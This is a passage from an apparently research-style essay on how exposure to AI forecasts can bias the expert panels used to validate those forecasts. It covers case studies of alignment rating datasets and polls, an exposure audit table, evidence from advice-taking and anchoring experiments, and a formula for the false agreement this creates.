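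Checking only the biggest disagreements favors the models even if their forecasts never sway the expert's judgment. Suppose Cooper misread ten critiques out of a hundred (the numbers are invented). Five of these mistakes put her rating far from the model's, and the other five happened to put it close. If she rereads only the critiques with large disagreements, she will correct the first five mistakes and leave the rest. Each correction makes her ratings more accurate, but the remaining mistakes bring her ratings close to the model's, so the test counts them as the model's successes.

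In a separate exercise on 52 critiques, Cooper rechecked nearly all her ratings, so this problem hardly arises there. Two ceilings that are easy to misread come from this exercise. Four to six experts first rated each critique independently. Cooper then double-checked her own ratings before she saw what the other experts had said, though she could see the judgments of the best model raters. Finally, the experts discussed their ratings in meetings for seven to eight hours and were told not to change a rating merely because others disagreed.

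Cooper and colleagues compared two sets of ratings using a loss that is 0 when they are identical. Half of the loss is the absolute difference in the overall score, and the other half is a weighted sum of differences on the other scales. If the expert used as the standard found a critique too unclear, only clarity and the overall score count. They treated the experts' average rating after discussion as close to the truth and asked what loss a judge would get by giving that average for every critique. That loss depends on which of Cooper's ratings serve as the label.

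| Ratings being scored | Ratings used as the label | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' final average | Cooper's first ratings | 0.126 |
| Experts' final average | Cooper's double-checked ratings | 0.079 |
| GPT-5 | Cooper's first ratings | 0.206 |
| GPT-5 | Cooper's double-checked ratings | not reported |
| GPT-5 | Experts' final average | 0.169 |

The fall from 0.126 to 0.079 doesn't measure the models' influence, because Cooper reread the critiques at the same time. Her impression was that seeing the models' judgments added little to the benefit of rereading. She may well be right, but nobody can test this because she didn't recheck a comparable set without the models. The final average also presumably includes her own final ratings, which would bring it closer to her checked ratings than to her first ones. Anything she took from a model could have entered the average in the same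 way.

The missing row, GPT-5's loss against Cooper's double-checked ratings, would be more informative. If that loss were much lower than the loss against her first ratings, an auditor would want to know whether GPT-5 was among the models she had consulted, which the paper doesn't specify. GPT-5's loss does fall from 0.206 against her first ratings to 0.169 against the final average, but an average of several people's ratings is less noisy than one person's first attempt, and the uncertainty on each number is about as large as the difference between them.

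It is also unclear which version of the ratings the published rankings use. The comparisons in the appendix specify Cooper's first ratings, but the main rankings from 2025 use Cooper's ratings without specifying a version. Epoch AI, a research institute that republishes the current LMCA scores, describes the label as the average of the experts' overall ratings, without separating first ratings from revised ones. Because there are only 2,140 ratings for 1,461 critiques, that average is one person's rating for more than half of the critiques. LMCA scores are now a correlation multiplied by 100, with an estimated ceiling of about 85, so they aren't comparable with the earlier 0.126 or 0.079. The best score on the whole index, 73.6 for Claude Opus 5, also includes two other tests.

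The team kept the original ratings, so it could settle most of this by scoring every model against both the original and revised ratings. If rereading only removed Cooper's slips, the scores of equally good models should rise by about the same amount. If the scores of the models she had consulted rose clearly more than the others, the checks had favored those models, either by swaying her or by leaving in place the mistakes she shared with them. The team would need to know which model ratings she saw for which critiques, and when.

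Model raters also helped choose the critiques. The team generated many critiques with models, had its best model judges rate them, and added those on which the judges' ratings differed most, along with some that were rated highly. Humans made the final selection. Using model ratings this way makes the dataset harder for the best models, but it doesn't show the expert how a model rated a critique. Cooper and colleagues hid the source of each critique from the raters, though they acknowledge that people can often recognize model-written text.

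Some early ratings came before they hid each item's source and tags. Partway through, they began using tags that would have biased the ratings, so they hid all tags. They don't list the tags, and there is no sign that any tag contained a model's rating. An audit would still need the date of each rating and a record of what was on the screen at the time.

### Polls and surveys with visible results

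People who run surveys of a field usually want others to read the results, and those readers may include the next survey's respondents. Seeing earlier respondents' answers is different from seeing a forecast, but if those respondents had seen one, their answers can pass its influence on to people who never saw it.

Visible results can also make a test too easy. If respondents drift toward the last published average, a predictor can do well by repeating it, so an evaluator should check whether the predictor does better than that.

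In 2026, CaML, a research group, ran monthly polls on AI alignment on the Effective Altruism Forum. Before opening the second round to the public, it gave the questions to a panel of fifteen alignment researchers, including the writer Scott Alexander and the philosopher Jeff Sebo, so the public's answers in that round can't have influenced the panel. But panelists could have read the more than sixty comments already posted on the first round. CaML doesn't say whether they had, or whether it showed them the earlier results. When it announced the second round to the public, it named some of the panelists but didn't include the panel's answers, which it promised to compare with the public's in a later report. It also doesn't say whether public voters could see others' votes before casting their own.

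At least one participant reported changing an answer considerably after a comment showed that they had misunderstood the question. The change was probably an improvement and involved no forecast, but a comment quoting a model's forecast could reach voters in the same way. Another commenter complained that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how CaML defined its terms. If the public's answers differ from the panel's, or one month's from the next, people may have read the questions differently. To distinguish this from the influence of comments, CaML would need to keep each person's first answer, any later change with its time, and a copy of what the page displayed at that moment.

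An older survey suggests which questions are most sensitive to published results. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop report the answers of about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through a post on the forum LessWrong. They asked respondents for their own views before asking them to predict the community's views. That order is sensible, since thinking about colleagues first could affect a respondent's own answer.

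The respondents predicted the community's ranking of research directions very well, but they were wrong about its views on timelines. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, though they predicted that other alignment researchers did. They also wrongly expected their colleagues to see work on AI capabilities as incompatible with alignment research. A forecast that corrected such a mistake would be news to most respondents, while they would learn little from an accurate forecast of the ranking. Someone who had thought she was in the minority might state her view more confidently after learning that most of her colleagues shared it. The survey didn't test how researchers would react to such forecasts, so this is a guess.

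Berg and colleagues published their anonymized raw data. This is good practice in most respects, but it lets later respondents look up the results, and because the answers are anonymous, outsiders can't tell which respondents did.

### Respondents who consult the same model

Even if a developer keeps a forecast secret, the panel may see something very like it. Suppose the predictor uses the same underlying model as a public chatbot, and a survey respondent asks the chatbot whether debate would stay reliable with superhuman debaters. Her judgment may then move toward the chatbot's answer, which may closely resemble the forecast.

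A model's own opinion may not differ much from its prediction of what researchers think. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 scored 60% on TASTE both when asked to predict a particular researcher's preference and when asked which proposal it thought was better. It may not have picked the same proposals each time, though, and Opus 5 scored 51% when predicting and 62% when judging for itself. Still, an evaluator can't assume that a respondent who asked only for the model's opinion wasn't exposed to a forecast.

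A respondent can also get a chatbot's opinion without asking for it. In TASTE, 9% of the disagreements came from one researcher being unaware of relevant earlier work. A rater might naturally use a chatbot to look up such work, and its summary may include a remark that the idea is promising or has already failed. A yes-or-no question about AI use would not distinguish this rater from one who pasted in the proposal and asked for a score. It is better to ask which model she used, what she asked it, and whether she had already written down her own answer.

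If nobody kept such records, the answers may offer some clues. Agreement with a good model on easy questions shows little, because independent experts would agree with it too. A respondent who shares a model's unusual mistakes is more suspicious, for example one who misreads a proposal that other experts and models understood. This is still weak evidence about any one person, because people can make the same mistake independently. It becomes more useful over many questions, especially if the respondent doesn't share other models' mistakes as often.

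### Why publications make weaker targets than surveys

Instead of running a survey, developers could score a predictor on what researchers later publish. Publications have several disadvantages as a test, but a careful paper may be closer than any poll to its author's reflective judgment. One of CaML's commenters said he didn't trust forecasts that people make in a few minutes on such hard questions. A researcher who defends a claim in a paper has usually thought about it for months and puts her reputation behind it.

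Forecasts are hard to trace into papers partly because papers rarely reveal what their authors had seen. Baig and colleagues are more open than most. In a statement at the end of their paper, they report using Claude and GPT models to write code, search the literature, and draft and edit text, and they take responsibility for the result. But readers can't tell from this whether a model suggested any particular judgment or only improved the wording. To find out, an auditor would need the authors' prompts and drafts, along with dated notes of what they believed before they used a model.

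Readers can't be relied on to spot a model's contribution either. In December 2025, before building TASTE, Baig and colleagues entered two model-written proposals in the selection round for a research fellowship without telling the selectors. They had picked the two from forty and edited them lightly. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. There were only two proposals, and the selectors weren't looking for AI text, but the result suggests that an auditor can't infer exposure from how a paper reads.

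Another disadvantage of publications is that researchers choose what to write about, so a forecast can change the result just by changing who writes. In a survey, everyone answers the same question. To use invented numbers, suppose forty researchers would average 40% if surveyed on the reliability of debate. Only the ten most optimistic write papers about it, and they average 70%. The developers then publish a forecast that the field will favor debate, which annoys five skeptics, who average 10%, enough to write replies. The average over published authors falls from 70% to 50%, although nobody has changed their mind.

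Citation counts, which Baig and colleagues mention as another way to measure research taste, have a similar problem. If a model recommends a paper, more people may read and cite it, and the model will then look like a good judge of papers.

An auditor also has to know whether the expert reached a verdict before or after the forecast came out, but a publication date shows only when the paper appeared. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* is dated 19 September 2025, and Baig and colleagues cite it as a 2026 preprint. An auditor could place a forecast from January 2026 before or after the paper, depending on which date they used. Neither date is when an expert rated a critique.

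Publications can still be a secondary check, especially on claims that an author recorded in a dated document before the forecast existed. They are least useful for showing that a whole field agrees with a predictor.

### Expert verdicts in the next model's training data

The experts' verdicts can also reach the model, which reverses the routes described so far. A model trained on web pages that include the results of an alignment survey may recall those results when asked to predict them. Berg and colleagues' raw data are public, and CaML planned to post its comparison of panel and public answers on two forums. The TASTE and LMCA teams release their data only on request, which lowers the risk, although the LMCA paper prints several critiques with their ratings.

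Verdicts can also enter a model's training indirectly. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* uses expert ratings from LMCA to train a judge, and proposes, as a next step, training other models to produce arguments that such a judge rates highly. Those models would learn from the LMCA ratings without seeing any of them, so a search of their training text for LMCA items would find nothing. To trace this influence, the developer would have to keep a record of every judge used in training and the data each judge learned from.

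The judge's improvement on unseen critiques remained after the researchers reworded them, which is good evidence that it hadn't merely memorized phrases. But keeping some items out of training can't correct for the experts' exposure to the models. If Cooper's checks had shifted her ratings toward the models, they would have done so in both the training and test items, and the judge would score higher for learning that shift.

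Anthropic employees helped develop both TASTE and the Conceptual Reasoning Index, and an Anthropic model has the top score on each. There is no published evidence that Anthropic trained on the ratings. Opus 5 came out after the TASTE raters had finished but scored only 51% at predicting their preferences. That would be surprising if it had learned the answers. An outside evaluator would still want to know who had access to the data and what the developers excluded from each training run.

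### An exposure audit

An evaluator can use the table below to check a finished test or to decide what to record in a new one. Each sign is a reason to investigate, but it can have an innocent explanation. Not finding a sign proves little if nobody kept the records that would show it.

| Route | Sign of a leak or bias | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Model ratings decide which items the experts see | The predictor does much better or worse on these items than on randomly chosen ones | The model and rule that admitted each item, plus a random set of items for comparison |
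| An expert checks her ratings against a model's | The models she consulted gain more from her revisions than equally good models she didn't consult | First and revised ratings with times, the model output she saw, her reason for each change, and whether she checked every item or only disagreements |
| Experts discuss items with each other | Partners agree with each other more than with people outside the discussion | Solo ratings, who talked to whom, transcripts, and which speakers had seen a forecast |
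| Respondents see earlier results or comments | Answers cluster near the earlier average, but only among people who saw it | What each person could see before answering, with first answers and later changes |
| Respondents consult a model related to the predictor | They share that model's unusual mistakes but not those of other models | The model and version, the prompt, and whether the person had already written down an answer |
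| Authors draft papers with AI help | The published judgment differs from the author's earlier notes and matches the model's suggestion | Dated notes from before the model was used, prompts, and drafts |
| A published forecast changes who writes about a topic | The balance of papers shifts while individual authors' views stay the same | Who was working on the topic beforehand, and their views at that time |
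| Expert verdicts enter a model's training | The predictor does better on released questions than on new ones of the same kind | Release dates, who had access, what each training run excluded, and the data behind any judge used in training |

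## Estimating how far experts move toward a forecast

A planner who can't measure *w*, the weight a researcher puts on the forecast, has to choose a value. For a researcher who sees a bare forecast while she is answering, a reasonable range is 0.2 to 0.5, with 0.35 as a central guess. If her blind judgment is 40% and the forecast is 60%, she would answer between 44% and 50%. The evidence comes mostly from experiments on doctors, grant reviewers and ordinary volunteers. None of the experiments tested alignment researchers, so the range is an extrapolation, and a planner should also check how her conclusions change if *w* is 0 or 0.65.

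### How experiments measure the weight

Most of the evidence comes from experiments with a simple format. A participant estimates a number, sees an adviser's estimate of the same number, and can then revise her own. Researchers calculate

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

This equals *w* as long as the participant would have repeated her first estimate if she hadn't seen the advice.

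*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, participants moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral, and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. If an adviser is as accurate as the participant and their errors are independent, moving halfway usually gives the best estimate, so people who move only a third of the way give such advice too little weight. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting, and one explanation is that people know their own reasons but not the adviser's.

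The average of individual weights can misstate how far a panel's average moves. Suppose the forecast is 60%. A researcher at 58% adopts it, and a researcher at 20% ignores it. Their weights are 1 and 0, which average 0.5, but the panel's average moves only from 39% to 40%, about 5% of the distance to the forecast. The average weight can also understate the panel's movement, if the people furthest from the forecast give it the most weight.

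Another problem is that researchers often count negative weights as 0 and weights above 1 as 1. People's answers shift a little by chance when they answer the same question twice. Shifts toward the advice then count as positive weights while shifts away from it count as 0, so the average weight will be positive even when the advice had no effect.

### Professionals who see an algorithm's estimate

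Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over fifteen years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in each of twenty tissue images. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time with an AI system's estimate and a visual explanation of it. When Rosbach and colleagues predicted the final estimates from the experts' first estimates and the AI's, the AI's estimate got a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own got 0.55. On another measure, which compares how far the final estimate lies from each of the other two, the AI's average weight was 0.51.

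Both figures probably overstate the AI's influence, because no group judged the images twice without seeing its estimates. Suppose an expert says 30% the first time and would have said 40% the second time anyway, because her answers vary. If the AI's estimate is 50%, the second measure gives it a weight of 0.5, even though it had no influence on her. The measure also ignores direction, so the weight would be positive even if she had moved away from the AI's estimate. The regression has a similar but less obvious problem. If the AI is reasonably accurate, its estimates and the expert's second estimates both correlate with the true percentages, so the AI's estimates would help predict hers even if she had never seen them.

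Drift was less of a problem in *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death* (Bruun, White and colleagues, 2022), because participants revised their answers immediately. In the trial, 283 palliative-care clinicians read summaries of five patients with advanced cancer and estimated each patient's chance of surviving two weeks. They then saw another estimate, which always came from the same prognostic algorithm. Bruun and colleagues told a random half of the clinicians that it came from the algorithm and the other half that it came from a clinician in another profession. On average, clinicians gave the estimate a weight of 0.44 when told it came from the algorithm and 0.31 when told it came from a clinician. Doctors gave it slightly less weight in both cases, 0.40 and 0.27.

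These clinicians gave the algorithm's advice more weight than a colleague's, even though Bruun and colleagues had told them the algorithm was only about as accurate as a doctor or nurse. But the label made little difference to the group averages, which both started at about 65% and finished at 69%. The advice averaged 76% over the five patients, so the average moved roughly 40% of the way toward it in the algorithm group and 36% in the clinician group. For an evaluator who scores a predictor against a panel's average, this small difference matters more than the larger difference in how much weight the clinicians gave the advice.

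General practitioners moved further. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, asked British GPs to estimate imaginary patients' risk of colorectal cancer before and after seeing the output of an established risk calculator. On average the GPs gave the calculator as much weight as their own judgment, and its influence did not fall much when it contradicted them. This suggests that experts may not dismiss a forecast that is badly wrong.

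The same GPs changed their referral decisions much less than their risk estimates. *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi, 2022) reports that the 157 GPs changed how inclined they were to refer a patient 26% of the time, but reversed the decision only 3% of the time. Alignment researchers' answers may therefore move less when a survey asks for a yes or no than when it asks for a probability. The exception would be a question on which many of them are close to undecided, since a small shift in opinion could then change many answers.

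In an earlier experiment that Pálfi and colleagues review, national-security professionals gave algorithmic advice a weight of 0.15 to 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for participants in other experiments by the same researchers. The professionals discounted the advice even on business forecasts and other questions outside their field, so they can't have done so simply because they knew the answers.

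The estimated weight people give to advice can depend on how it is measured. In an experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made forecasts, saw advice, and revised their forecasts. When the researchers fitted a single weight to all the answers, advice from a "personal AI" had a weight of 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.70. When they instead averaged the individual weights, leaving out cases where the advice was close to the first forecast and cutting off values outside 0 to 1, the weight was 0.41. A human expert's advice had a weight of 0.44 by the same measure, so participants gave the two nearly equal weight. An "enterprise AI" had a fitted weight of 0.65, the highest in any of these studies.

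When participants saw both AI systems' advice together, they gave their own forecast a weight of only 0.35. Researchers on a validation panel may face a similar situation if they ask two chatbots and both agree with the predictor.

### Reviewers who see other people's scores

Experts who review grant proposals have a task closer to that of an alignment panel, because they judge open-ended work with no answer key. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, ran experiments inside two real grant competitions at an American medical school, with 369 reviewers in total. After scoring a proposal, most reviewers saw a range of scores that Lane and colleagues had made up but presented as coming from other experts. The reviewers could then change their own overall score, on a scale from 1 to 8 in one competition and from 1 to 9 in the other.

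Compared with reviewers who saw scores in line with their own, those who saw lower scores lowered theirs by 0.76 points, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. A control group saw only its own scores again, and nobody in it made any changes. This is some evidence against random drift, but the group had only 34 reviewers in one competition and three in the other.

Lane and colleagues conclude that bad news moves reviewers more than good news. Part of the difference may come from reviewers who gave very high or very low scores, since they could be shown disagreement in only one direction. Among reviewers who gave middling scores, scores moved down by 0.63 and up by 0.56 in the simplest comparison. But when Lane and colleagues compared different proposals by the same reviewer, the gap was large again, at 0.91 down and 0.51 up. A planner might reasonably allow for pessimistic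 forecasts moving experts somewhat more than optimistic ones.

We can roughly convert these shifts into weights. In the first competition, the invented scores were two or three points from the reviewer's own. A shift of 0.45 to 0.76 points over that distance gives a weight between about 0.15 and 0.4. The calculation is crude because the shifts combine data from both competitions, and distances varied more in the second.

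The average also combines people who moved with people who didn't. Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’* reports that 47.1% of reviewers in the first experiment changed their score. Across both competitions, Lane and colleagues found only two changes away from the opinion attributed to other reviewers. A negative *w* is therefore possible for an individual, but these experiments give little reason to expect one for a whole panel.

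In the second competition, Lane and colleagues also asked reviewers to explain their decisions. One reviewer lowered her score for a proposal from 5 to 3 after seeing scores of 1 to 3. She explained that the applicants had no plan to control for a factor that strongly affects gut bacteria. The flaw may well have been real, but she went looking for it because of invented scores. An alignment researcher could likewise give a sincere and convincing argument for her new answer that she would never have looked for without the forecast, so her explanation can't show that the forecast didn't influence her.

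### Trials that found little or no effect

The largest recent trial on machine-learning researchers found that allowing limited use of language models had almost no effect on reviewers' judgments. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, studied reviewing at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference with about 17,900 reviewers. They randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to evaluate it. Acceptance rates under the two policies were 27.0% and 26.5%, average scores were 3.31 and 3.32, and reviewers' confidence was nearly identical. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer.

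The policies changed behavior. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy reported using a language model, compared with 22.5% under the ban. Of the reviewers under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted to at least one forbidden use. So the trial is decent evidence that ordinary use of language models doesn't make reviewers more generous or harsher overall.

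Kim and colleagues' result is weaker evidence about *w*, because they didn't show reviewers a forecast, and equal averages can hide large shifts. Suppose a model rates half the papers one point higher than a reviewer would and the other half one point lower. If she moves halfway toward the model on every paper, all her scores change by half a point but her average stays the same. Detecting this would require comparing each score with the model's rating of that paper. Kim and colleagues also describe an earlier randomized study of more than 20,000 reviews at another conference, ICLR 2025, in which 27% of reviewers who received automated feedback revised their reviews. The feedback was about the review rather than a prediction of the score, but it shows that researchers in this field respond to automated comments.

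*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants decided how much real money to donate after talking with a chatbot, talking with another person, or receiving no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and the chatbots gave more facts and more often defended a recommendation. Yet donations did not differ between the three groups, so people evidently can find an adviser convincing without doing what it recommends. Still, a donation depends partly on what someone values and can afford, whereas a researcher's estimate of whether debate works depends more on what she thinks other people know. The result fits better with the GPs who revised their risk estimates but kept their decisions than with advice having no effect on estimates.

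Two other null results come from peer review before reviewers had today's models. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (2020) tested at ICML 2020 whether reviewers follow the first opinion voiced in a discussion. It found no evidence that they do, according to *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023). The reviewers had already written their own reviews when the discussion started. This result concerns only the order of speakers, and discussion as a whole can still have a strong effect. Liu and colleagues cite several studies of grant reviewing in which disagreement fell greatly after reviewers talked.

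Liu and colleagues ran their own trial to test whether reviewers who have already scored a paper revise that score too little when they learn something new. They asked 108 researchers who had recently published in or near computer science to review a fake paper whose main result appeared in an animated graph. Some of the researchers first saw only a frozen frame, in which the paper's method barely improved on the baseline. After these reviewers had scored the paper, Liu and colleagues blamed a technical error, showed them the full animation with a much better result, and let them revise their scores. The control group saw the full animation from the start.

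The frozen graph lowered the first scores. A random reviewer from the control group had a 64% chance of giving the paper's evaluation a higher score than a random reviewer who had seen the frozen version, counting ties as half. After the revisions, that chance was 49%, so the trial found no sign that reviewers were stuck near their first scores. A trial of this size could have missed a small effect. It also gave reviewers an unusually clear reason to change their minds, which a forecast about superhuman debate can't do.

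### Separating the number, the information and the wish to agree

A researcher may move toward a forecast because the number sticks in her mind, because she takes it as evidence, or because she would rather agree with her colleagues. These causes call for different remedies. Writing down an answer before seeing the forecast might reduce the number's influence, and answering anonymously would reduce the pressure to conform. If she moves because the forecast contains information, neither remedy will keep her answer independent, so the evaluator has to withhold the forecast.

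Experiments on anchoring are the best evidence about the effect of the number itself. Participants typically consider whether a quantity is higher or lower than a given number, then estimate the quantity. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found a large average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. The effect was still large after the researchers allowed for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But it was smaller, or absent, when the number was random, when participants merely happened to see it, or when they had an incentive to be accurate. This suggests that anchoring occurs partly because participants treat the number as a hint.

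An effect in standard deviations doesn't translate directly into *w*, because it leaves out how far apart the anchors were. Suppose people's answers have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. An effect of 0.825 then means that the high-anchor and low-anchor groups end up 16.5 points apart. With hypothetical anchors of 10% and 90%, that gap is about a fifth of the distance between the anchors, so the weight is about 0.2. If the anchors were instead 30% and 70%, the same effect would give a weight of about 0.4. A large anchoring effect is therefore compatible with a modest weight on the forecast.

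Among the studies of experts, Bruun and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the source's reputation, because both groups of clinicians saw identical numbers and only the label differed. Lane and colleagues weakened the social motive by keeping reviewers anonymous to one another, and still found shifts. The scores they showed were invented, but the reviewers believed they came from experts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number itself from the effect of what the reviewers thought it meant.

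Questions with known answers can show whether exposure makes experts more accurate. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, the experts' average error without time pressure fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 when they had the AI's estimate, so the estimate contained useful information. But the experts also moved toward the AI when its estimate was poor, although less strongly. Doctors use a 25% threshold to decide whether a sample contains enough tumor for a certain DNA test. Experts switched to the AI's side of this threshold in 67 cases, correctly in 29 and wrongly in 38. Whether the experts were right to listen to the AI therefore depends on whether accuracy is measured by average error or by these switches.

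Nobody can do this check directly for conceptual questions in alignment. An evaluator could try it on related questions, such as the results of experiments that colleagues have finished but not published. If researchers became more accurate after seeing the predictor's forecasts of those results, they would have some reason to rely on its forecasts. This wouldn't show that they should rely on its forecasts about superhuman debate, which may be much less accurate or may never be checked.

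To separate the causes of a shift toward a forecast, an evaluator could ask alignment researchers the same question and randomly assign what they see with it. Some would see no number. Others would see 60%, described as a random draw, as an AI system's forecast of their colleagues' average answer, or as that forecast with its reasons attached. The difference between answers given with no number and with the random number would measure the effect of seeing the number itself. Any further shift when the 60% was described as the AI system's forecast would show how much researchers relied on it as evidence, including evidence of what their colleagues think. If that shift grew when researchers had to sign their answers, some of it probably came from a wish to agree. Forty researchers would be too few if each answered only one question, so each would need to answer many, with the version varying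 from question to question.

Showing reasons with a forecast may move people toward it regardless of how good the reasons are. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), participants predicted sale prices with an AI system's help. Their predictions tended to end up closer to the AI's when it came with SHAP, a standard explanation that shows how much each input contributed to the AI's prediction. Adding a modified explanation alongside SHAP did not increase anchoring in this way. A planner who attaches reasons to forecasts should therefore expect a higher *w*, and shouldn't assume the increase reflects better reasoning by the panel.

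### What makes the pull stronger or weaker

People rely more on others when they are unsure. Bailey and colleagues found that participants gave advice more weight on subjective and uncertain questions than on objective ones, at least when the adviser was described neutrally. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants used an AI system's recommendations to help them estimate from photographs how likely people were to be over 21. A participant who was 40 points more confident in her own estimates, on a scale from 0 to 100, gave the AI about 0.11 less weight.

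In the same experiment, participants who thought the AI was 40 percentage points more accurate gave it about 0.14 more weight. This is a correlation, but an earlier experiment that Pálfi and colleagues describe randomly assigned participants to a good or a bad adviser. After learning from feedback how accurate their adviser was, participants gave the good one a weight of 0.52 and the bad one 0.26. A predictor that starts to do well on public tests could therefore become more influential, so a value of *w* that was right for an early version may be too low for a later one.

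Experts usually give advice less weight than novices do, but they still give it some. Among the pathologists, the weight was 0.06 lower for each of three steps up in experience, from under five years to over fifteen. Palliative-care clinicians with more than five years in the specialty gave advice a weight of about 0.35, compared with 0.43 for newer ones, though total years in healthcare made no clear difference. Times Higher Education reported that very highly cited grant reviewers changed their scores less often than others. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants made investment decisions with an AI assistant. Those who described themselves as less experienced investors felt more influenced by the AI and moved more toward its advice, even though the experienced investors rated it higher on moral trust.

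All of these studies compare people who may differ in ways other than expertise. *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully* describes two experiments with 567 participants in which the researchers created the difference in expertise by training some participants in a visual estimation task. The trained participants were less susceptible to anchors. This supports the idea that knowing the task helps, although a task that people can learn in one experiment is very different from predicting how debate works between superhuman systems, where nobody gets feedback on their predictions.

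Selecting people who resist anchoring does not seem feasible at present. Röseler (2024) collected a large dataset on individual differences in anchoring and found that most tasks measure them very unreliably. Someone who ignores an anchor in a screening test may therefore follow the next one.

Time pressure is easier to control. When pathologists had ten seconds per image, the AI's weight in the regression rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Giving panelists enough time is therefore sensible, but it would not bring *w* close to zero.

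The effect of committing to an answer first is less certain. In almost all of the advice experiments, participants had already written down an estimate, so the results may understate how far a survey respondent moves after reading the forecast before forming a view. But in Liu and colleagues' trial, the closest test of this, people who had committed to a score gave about the same final score as people who saw everything at once. Asking for an answer first gives the evaluator a useful record of the blind judgment, but the answer given after the forecast still isn't blind.

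Experts may also react to what they think the evaluator will do with their answers. *Judgmental Interventions and Behavioral Change*, by Petropoulos and Nikopoulos (2023), describes an experiment in which participants adjusted a statistical system's forecasts. They made larger adjustments when they learned that the final forecast would be an average of theirs and the system's, apparently to offset the averaging. Alignment researchers who expect an evaluator to correct their answers for exposure to a forecast might exaggerate too. Collecting the answers before describing any correction would be safer.

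### Applying the evidence to alignment researchers

No group in these experiments matches a panel of alignment researchers. The ICML reviewers are closest by profession, and some probably work on alignment, but their trial tested a policy. The grant reviewers had the most similar task. The clinicians saw output from the most similar kind of source, an algorithm that gives a probability, but the answers to their questions eventually become known.

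A forecast of expert opinion also differs from ordinary advice. The risk calculator gives a GP an estimate of the thing she is judging, such as a 10% risk that her patient has cancer. A forecast that researchers will average 60% gives a researcher a machine's estimate of what her colleagues think. She has to decide both whether to believe the forecast and whether her colleagues are worth following. If she doubts either, *w* should be lower than in the medical studies. However, she may also feel some pressure to agree with her colleagues, which an anonymous calculator doesn't create, and this could raise *w*.

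Researchers might give forecasts a high weight because the questions are very uncertain, and even the experienced researchers in TASTE often disagreed about which of two proposals was better. Forecasts may also come with arguments that a researcher hasn't seen. But many alignment researchers have thought about these questions for years and defended a view in public, and they know better than most people how language models fail. Researchers who know that the best model in TASTE only narrowly beat chance have little reason to defer to a predictor, and might behave more like the national-security professionals than the GPs.

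Delay probably also matters. In the advice experiments, participants revised their estimates while looking at the advice or soon after seeing it. A researcher who read a forecast in a blog post a month before a survey may have forgotten the number, though she may remember an argument that came with it. None of these studies measured how quickly the effect fades.

The table gives values for three situations. They are judgments based on the evidence above and not statistical intervals.

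| How the forecast reaches the researcher | Central *w* | Range to try | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| She read the bare number weeks ago, or has little trust in the predictor | 0.1 | 0 to 0.3 | National-security professionals at 0.15 to 0.30, with a reduction for delay |
| She sees the bare number while answering | 0.35 | 0.2 to 0.5 | Bailey and colleagues, Bruun and colleagues, and the rough conversion from Lane and colleagues |
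| She trusts the predictor and reads its reasons while answering | 0.5 | 0.35 to 0.65 | Pálfi and colleagues, Rosbach and colleagues, and *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* |

The weight of 0.5 in the debate example is at the top of the middle range, so that example assumes fairly impressionable researchers. A planner should also try a panel whose members move by different amounts. Bruun and colleagues' average weight over both groups was 0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.35, so some clinicians must have barely moved while others went most of the way. For forty researchers, an average weight of 0.35 could mean that everyone moves about a third of the way, or that fourteen adopt the forecast and twenty-six ignore it. If the adopters and the rest started with the same average answer, both panels would also end with the same average, but the second would contain fourteen identical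 answers.

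## Calculating the false agreement that exposure creates

Someone who has settled on values for the exposure share and the weight on the forecast can calculate how much better a published forecast will look than it is. Write *y* for the panel's average blind judgment and *p* for the forecast. Researchers who haven't seen the forecast average *y*. Those who have seen it move a fraction *w* of the way toward *p*. If they make up a fraction *e* of the panel, and their blind opinions were no different on average from everyone else's, the survey returns

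(1 − e)y + e[y + w(p − y)] = y + ew(p − y).

Subtracting this from *p* gives the error the developers will report:

reported error = (1 − ew)(p − y).

Exposure therefore multiplies the true error by (1 − ew), and the squared error by (1 − ew)².

The debate example has so far used a weight of 0.5, which is rather high for a bare number. With a weight of 0.4 and the same blind average of 40%, forecast of 60% and exposure of half the panel, *ew* is 0.2 and the survey average is 44%. The error falls from 20 points to 16, and the squared error from 0.040 to 0.0256, or by 36%. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, steering accounts for the whole reduction of 0.0144. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) calls the 4-point difference between the survey average and the blind average performative bias.

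The average depends only on the product *ew*. The table shows the reported error for a forecast whose true error is 20 points, using the three central weights suggested by the experiments on advice.

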